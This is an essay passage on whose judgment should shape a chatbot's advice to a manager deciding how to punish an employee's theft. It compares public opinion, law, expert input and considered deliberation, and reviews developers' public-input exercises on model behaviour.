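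Testing raters' answers would be fairer than testing the raters themselves. A company could show raters the same theft with employees of different races and discount raters who are harsher towards one race. The test should also count unequal leniency, such as a warning for a White employee where a Black employee would be dismissed. It would miss someone who is harsh to everyone because she pictures a Black offender whenever she thinks about crime. It also needs many cases per rater, since one inconsistent pair may be an accident.

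Somebody has to decide what counts as prejudice and how much of it should disqualify a rater. If the designers decide after seeing the labels, they can remove whichever raters they disagree with, giving their own views the public's authority. This would be harder if people outside the company applied a published rule that was set before rating began. The rule still wouldn't be neutral, because outsiders also disagree about where prejudice begins.

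### Four ways to answer the manager

The simplest way to respect public opinion is to mirror it. If 60% of adults would give the employee a warning, the chatbot recommends a warning, or recommends it to 60% of managers. But a popular punishment can be unjust, and the employee has no reason to accept it just because many strangers would choose it after a moment's thought. Defenders of mirroring can reply, as Bennett does about judges, that the alternative is to trust a smaller group that is also fallible. That is a good reason for a company not to rely on its own opinions, but a weaker reason to copy the public's, especially since the chatbot's recommendation would then depend on the country, the year and the wording of the question.

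A chatbot could instead defer to the law and to experts. This would help with part of the answer, since a manager needs to know what an employer may legally do, and research on young offenders may be useful. But the law often permits both a dismissal and a warning, and a criminologist may know which is more likely to prevent another theft without knowing what the employee deserves. Experts don't always keep politics out, either. Roberts and Pina-Sánchez's *From Principles to Populism* reports that sentencing guidelines in England and Wales failed to prevent longer sentences or political interference. The best argument for deferring to the law is that laws are public and people can challenge them in court, which they can't do with a reward model. Facts can also reduce disagreement about values. In Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's studies, information about plausible treatment programmes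 affected what people thought offenders deserved.

Another possibility is to give more weight to people who have studied the case and heard the arguments. De Keijser's objection applies here, because people who took no part may not see the result as theirs. Whoever writes the briefing also has a lot of influence. A booklet about teenagers with police records would probably favour Answer B, and one about small shops ruined by theft would favour Answer A. Bennett's distinction between being accepted and being justified helps with De Keijser's objection, because a well-considered view can be the better guide even if it is unpopular. A chatbot also has an advantage over a court, since it can give every user the same facts and arguments that the panel heard. The briefing remains a problem, though advocates of both answers could check it. Considered opinion seems a better basis for a default recommendation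 than a quick poll, as long as nobody chooses it in the hope of a particular result. It isn't always more lenient, since discussion made the mock juries' awards harsher.

Finally, the chatbot could describe the disagreement and leave the choice to the manager. Even this apparently neutral approach has effects. If the manager has already decided to call the police, a balanced answer leaves that plan in place, and the person who suffers the consequences isn't part of the conversation. The designers also choose which options to include and which to put first. Coyne notes that even a refusal to answer a political question raises doubts about democratic legitimacy.

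One argument for this approach is that the manager will make the decision anyway and knows things the chatbot doesn't, such as whether money has gone missing before. Another is that a chatbot that gives thousands of managers the same recommendation has more influence over how employers treat theft than one that sets out the reasons on each side. The second kind of chatbot can still ask whether anyone has heard the employee's explanation, and mention that a manager can dismiss her after a warning but can't easily take back a police report. Some people would say, with some justification, that this last point already favours Answer B, but leaving it out would favour Answer A.

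A company can combine these approaches, with the law setting the limits, experts supplying facts and the chatbot describing how informed people disagree. But the manager may then ask which answer the chatbot would choose. If it replies, the company has to decide whose judgment that reply should follow.

### What developers have asked the public

Developers have begun asking the public how chatbots should behave, but the best-known exercises have had little to do with punishment. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes one that the company ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and location, voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed their own, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The average participant voted 34 times, and so judged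 only a small fraction of the statements. Participants broadly agreed on most statements, although the software identified two groups with different opinions. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model.

None of the 75 principles concerns how harshly anyone should treat an offender. The closest are instructions to prefer the response that least endorses torture, slavery or cruelty, the one that is most law-abiding, and the one that is most fair and impartial. These are compatible with both answers about the till. Another is to prefer the response "least likely to judge and condemn users", which in this case protects the manager but not the employee. Two others, on presenting all sides of a situation and acknowledging that there can be more than one correct answer, would probably affect the advice most, and they favour setting out the disagreement.

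OpenAI ran a similarly sized but more international exercise on its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 requests. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

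The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. The model that applied the Spec had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from earlier raters rather than the document. Participants also had to read English, and OpenAI chose the requests. Even if people agree on honesty or fairness, we can't infer much about whether they would agree on what to do with a thief.

In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated its participants as evidence rather than an authority. Researchers and a model turned the rankings into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without taking the final proposals back to the participants. OpenAI had reasons for keeping control. For example, someone judging a single answer might not consider the risk that a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. The company also acknowledged that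 such an automated process may not be legitimate enough.

The same participants wrote and rated criteria for good answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is the resulting dataset of 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. In one example, fairly close to the shop case, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

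Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset that has up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request. For the manager's request, it includes a warning about legal penalties and a challenge to the stereotype, but omits the moral objection and the neutral tone. The researchers say the short version often reflects participants' dominant views. If a company used the same method for the theft, it might keep "explain the law" and "hear the employee's side" but lose the disagreement about whether to dismiss her.

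When asked how a chatbot should discuss whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted arguments on both sides so that users could reach their own conclusions. They might want the same for a question about theft, but a manager who asks about an employee's theft, unlike a user who asks about basic income, will make a decision about someone else the next morning. A survey about punishment should therefore ask people what they would want the chatbot to tell the manager if they were the employee, as well as if they were the manager.

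OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback. To give the public authority over advice on punishment, a company would have to recruit a representative sample and promise in advance to follow the results within limits it had already published.
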